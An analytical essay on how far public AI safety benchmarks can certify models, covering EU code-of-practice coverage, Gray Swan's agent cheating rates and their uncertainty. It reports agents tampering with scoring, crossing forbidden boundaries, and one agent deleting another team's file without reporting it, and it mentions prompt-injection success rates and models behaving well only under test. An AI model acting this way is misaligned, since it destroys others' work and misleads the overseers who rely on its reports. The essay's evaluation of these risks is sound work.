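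The same problem appears on a larger scale in European rules for the most capable general-purpose models. A code of practice under the AI Act expects their developers to identify serious risks, assess and reduce them, monitor the model after release, and report incidents. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) asked how much of this work public benchmarks could support. They had an AI judge match 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of them in common use by large AI companies, to the 13 abilities and nine tendencies that the code lists. Five of these 22 categories matched no questions.

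The researchers then grouped the categories under the code's four main risks. A question can count more than once.

| Risk | Matches counted | Matches on the central dangerous ability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 31 on hacking |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 17 on knowledge of such weapons |
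| Loss of control | 844 | 0 on evading oversight, copying itself or automating AI research |

The last column suggests that manipulation is less well covered than Prandi and colleagues conclude. Most of the matches for manipulation are questions about facts, which the judge counted as tests of "hallucination" because a model might answer them falsely. A wrong answer in a history exam is poor evidence about whether a model manipulates people, so a developer could truthfully report that it had run more than 170,000 questions relevant to manipulation and have learned almost nothing about it. Similarly, 813 of the 844 matches for loss of control concern "misalignment", and these are mostly philosophy exam questions that test knowledge of moral theories.

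The counts are rough. The judge agreed well with human experts on a sample of 597 questions, but a sample that small would contain few or no examples of the rarest categories, so it can't show how reliably the judge identifies them. The judge also classified 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic problems, as testing a tendency to use abilities harmfully, which is hard to believe. The zeros are more convincing, since exam questions or a bias test are unlikely to reveal whether a model can copy itself.

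Prandi and colleagues show that the best-known benchmark scores couldn't discharge developers' duties, but their study doesn't prove that developers are using the scores to escape those duties. They acknowledge that companies also commission specialised tests from organisations such as METR, which they left out because the results are often confidential. Of the four ways a test result can do harm as a certificate, this one has the least direct evidence, because hardly anyone records how a decision-maker would have acted without the number. The city could guard against it with little effort by requiring a named official to sign the decision to launch and explain what the test didn't cover.

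### What a table of cheating rates supports

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public record of its safety tests. One of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, including these:

| Model | Cheating rate |
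|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

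A company choosing an agent for similar work can conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra is a much safer choice than Gemini 3.8 Flash, because no plausible marking error would reverse their ranking. Even if Gray Swan had missed half of Astra's cheating and half of Gray Swan's accusations against Flash were false, Astra's cheating rate would be 1.6% and Flash's would be 31.4%.

The company can't conclude much from the smaller gaps. According to Faisal, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. If the figure for Gemini 4 Neon is at least as uncertain, the 3.9-point difference between them could be due to chance. The two averages can't settle the matter, but Gray Swan used the same scenarios for both models, so it might be settled by comparing the results scenario by scenario.

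An average over 25 scenarios can also hide where the cheating happens. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. If the company's work resembles that one scenario, the first model would cheat it constantly. Faisal reports that Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment as well as the totals, so a buyer can and should check where each model cheats before comparing totals.

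The table doesn't cover other kinds of conduct, where the ranking can be very different. When Gray Swan tested whether attackers could take over an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads, Google's newest models were among the best. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), which is based on TechCrunch's coverage, attackers succeeded within 15 different attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company whose agents read emails from strangers might care more about these results than those in the table.

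Even the ranking for cheating may depend on the test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside a task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that in its July cybersecurity tests, UK AISI found attempted cheating in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs by three OpenAI models, and in 7.8% and 9.1% of runs by two Claude models. This reverses Gray Swan's ranking. UK AISI tested older models on different tasks, so the results don't contradict each other, but a buyer shouldn't treat "OpenAI's models cheat least" as a lasting fact about the company.

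Both kinds of figure also depend on how well the testers detect cheating. The institute calls its rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST similarly describes its figures as detections by its current tool "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". That caution was justified, because NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of records from one hacking benchmark, Cybench, while Kouremetis found it in 37.1% of the passes in the audit described above. The figures have different denominators and cover different models, but Kouremetis treats the gap as a sign that earlier audits had made the problem look marginal.

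Some readers will extend the result to more serious situations, as the headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, already does. This has some support, since Anthropic reported in August that models which learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. A high cheating rate is therefore a reasonable warning, but a low one is much weaker reassurance, because a model might behave well when deleting files and badly when it has more to gain, or might behave well only because it recognises the test.

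The city can learn almost nothing from the table about whether the chatbot gives residents equal advice. If the vendor's bid mentions that its chatbot runs on the model with the lowest cheating rate, that is useful only if the chatbot also acts for residents, such as by submitting forms. Even then, Gray Swan tested the model in its own scenarios, without the vendor's instructions and software. The city would learn more from running a hundred representative tasks on the vendor's actual system, though finding no cheating would only put the rate below about 3%.

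### Are rough scores better than none?

Supporters of public scores can accept nearly all of this. Without Gray Swan's table, buyers would have to choose a model based on price, reputation and the developers' own tests. Most public safety data comes from developers. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, which gives it some of the same motives as a lenient certifier. It keeps its test items private, which makes them harder to train on but also prevents buyers from judging how closely the scenarios resemble their own work.

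Faisal says that a low cheating score "is no safety certificate" but is an independent yardstick. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter told TechCrunch that he hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", with companies competing on safety as well as ability. That could happen, and it would justify tolerating considerable measurement error. But a race also makes the score a target, so the publicity that encourages developers to reduce cheating also encourages them to reduce whatever Gray Swan detects. Using private scenarios and renewing them regularly would keep the cheating Gray Swan detects closer to the cheating that actually occurs.

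Branford and Kraft, among the harsher critics, concede that benchmarks persist partly because nobody has a better alternative. Prandi and colleagues don't propose abandoning benchmarks, but they want regulators to ask for a portfolio of evidence that includes attempts to break the system and monitoring in use.

A rough score can be worse than none, chiefly because it may lead a buyer to drop a better check. Suppose 20 of 100 chatbots on the market are unsound. A pilot with real residents would catch 80% of them, so cities that run pilots would launch four. A rough public score would catch only half, so cities that rely on the score alone would launch ten. Cities that use both would launch two, if the pilot and the score make independent mistakes. The score therefore prevents harm whenever a city adds it to its existing checks, but causes harm if the city drops the pilot to save money.

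A rough score can help a town that must choose between eight vendors. The town can drop the vendors with very bad results, keep the three or four that the score can't separate, and spend its limited money on trying those out with residents.
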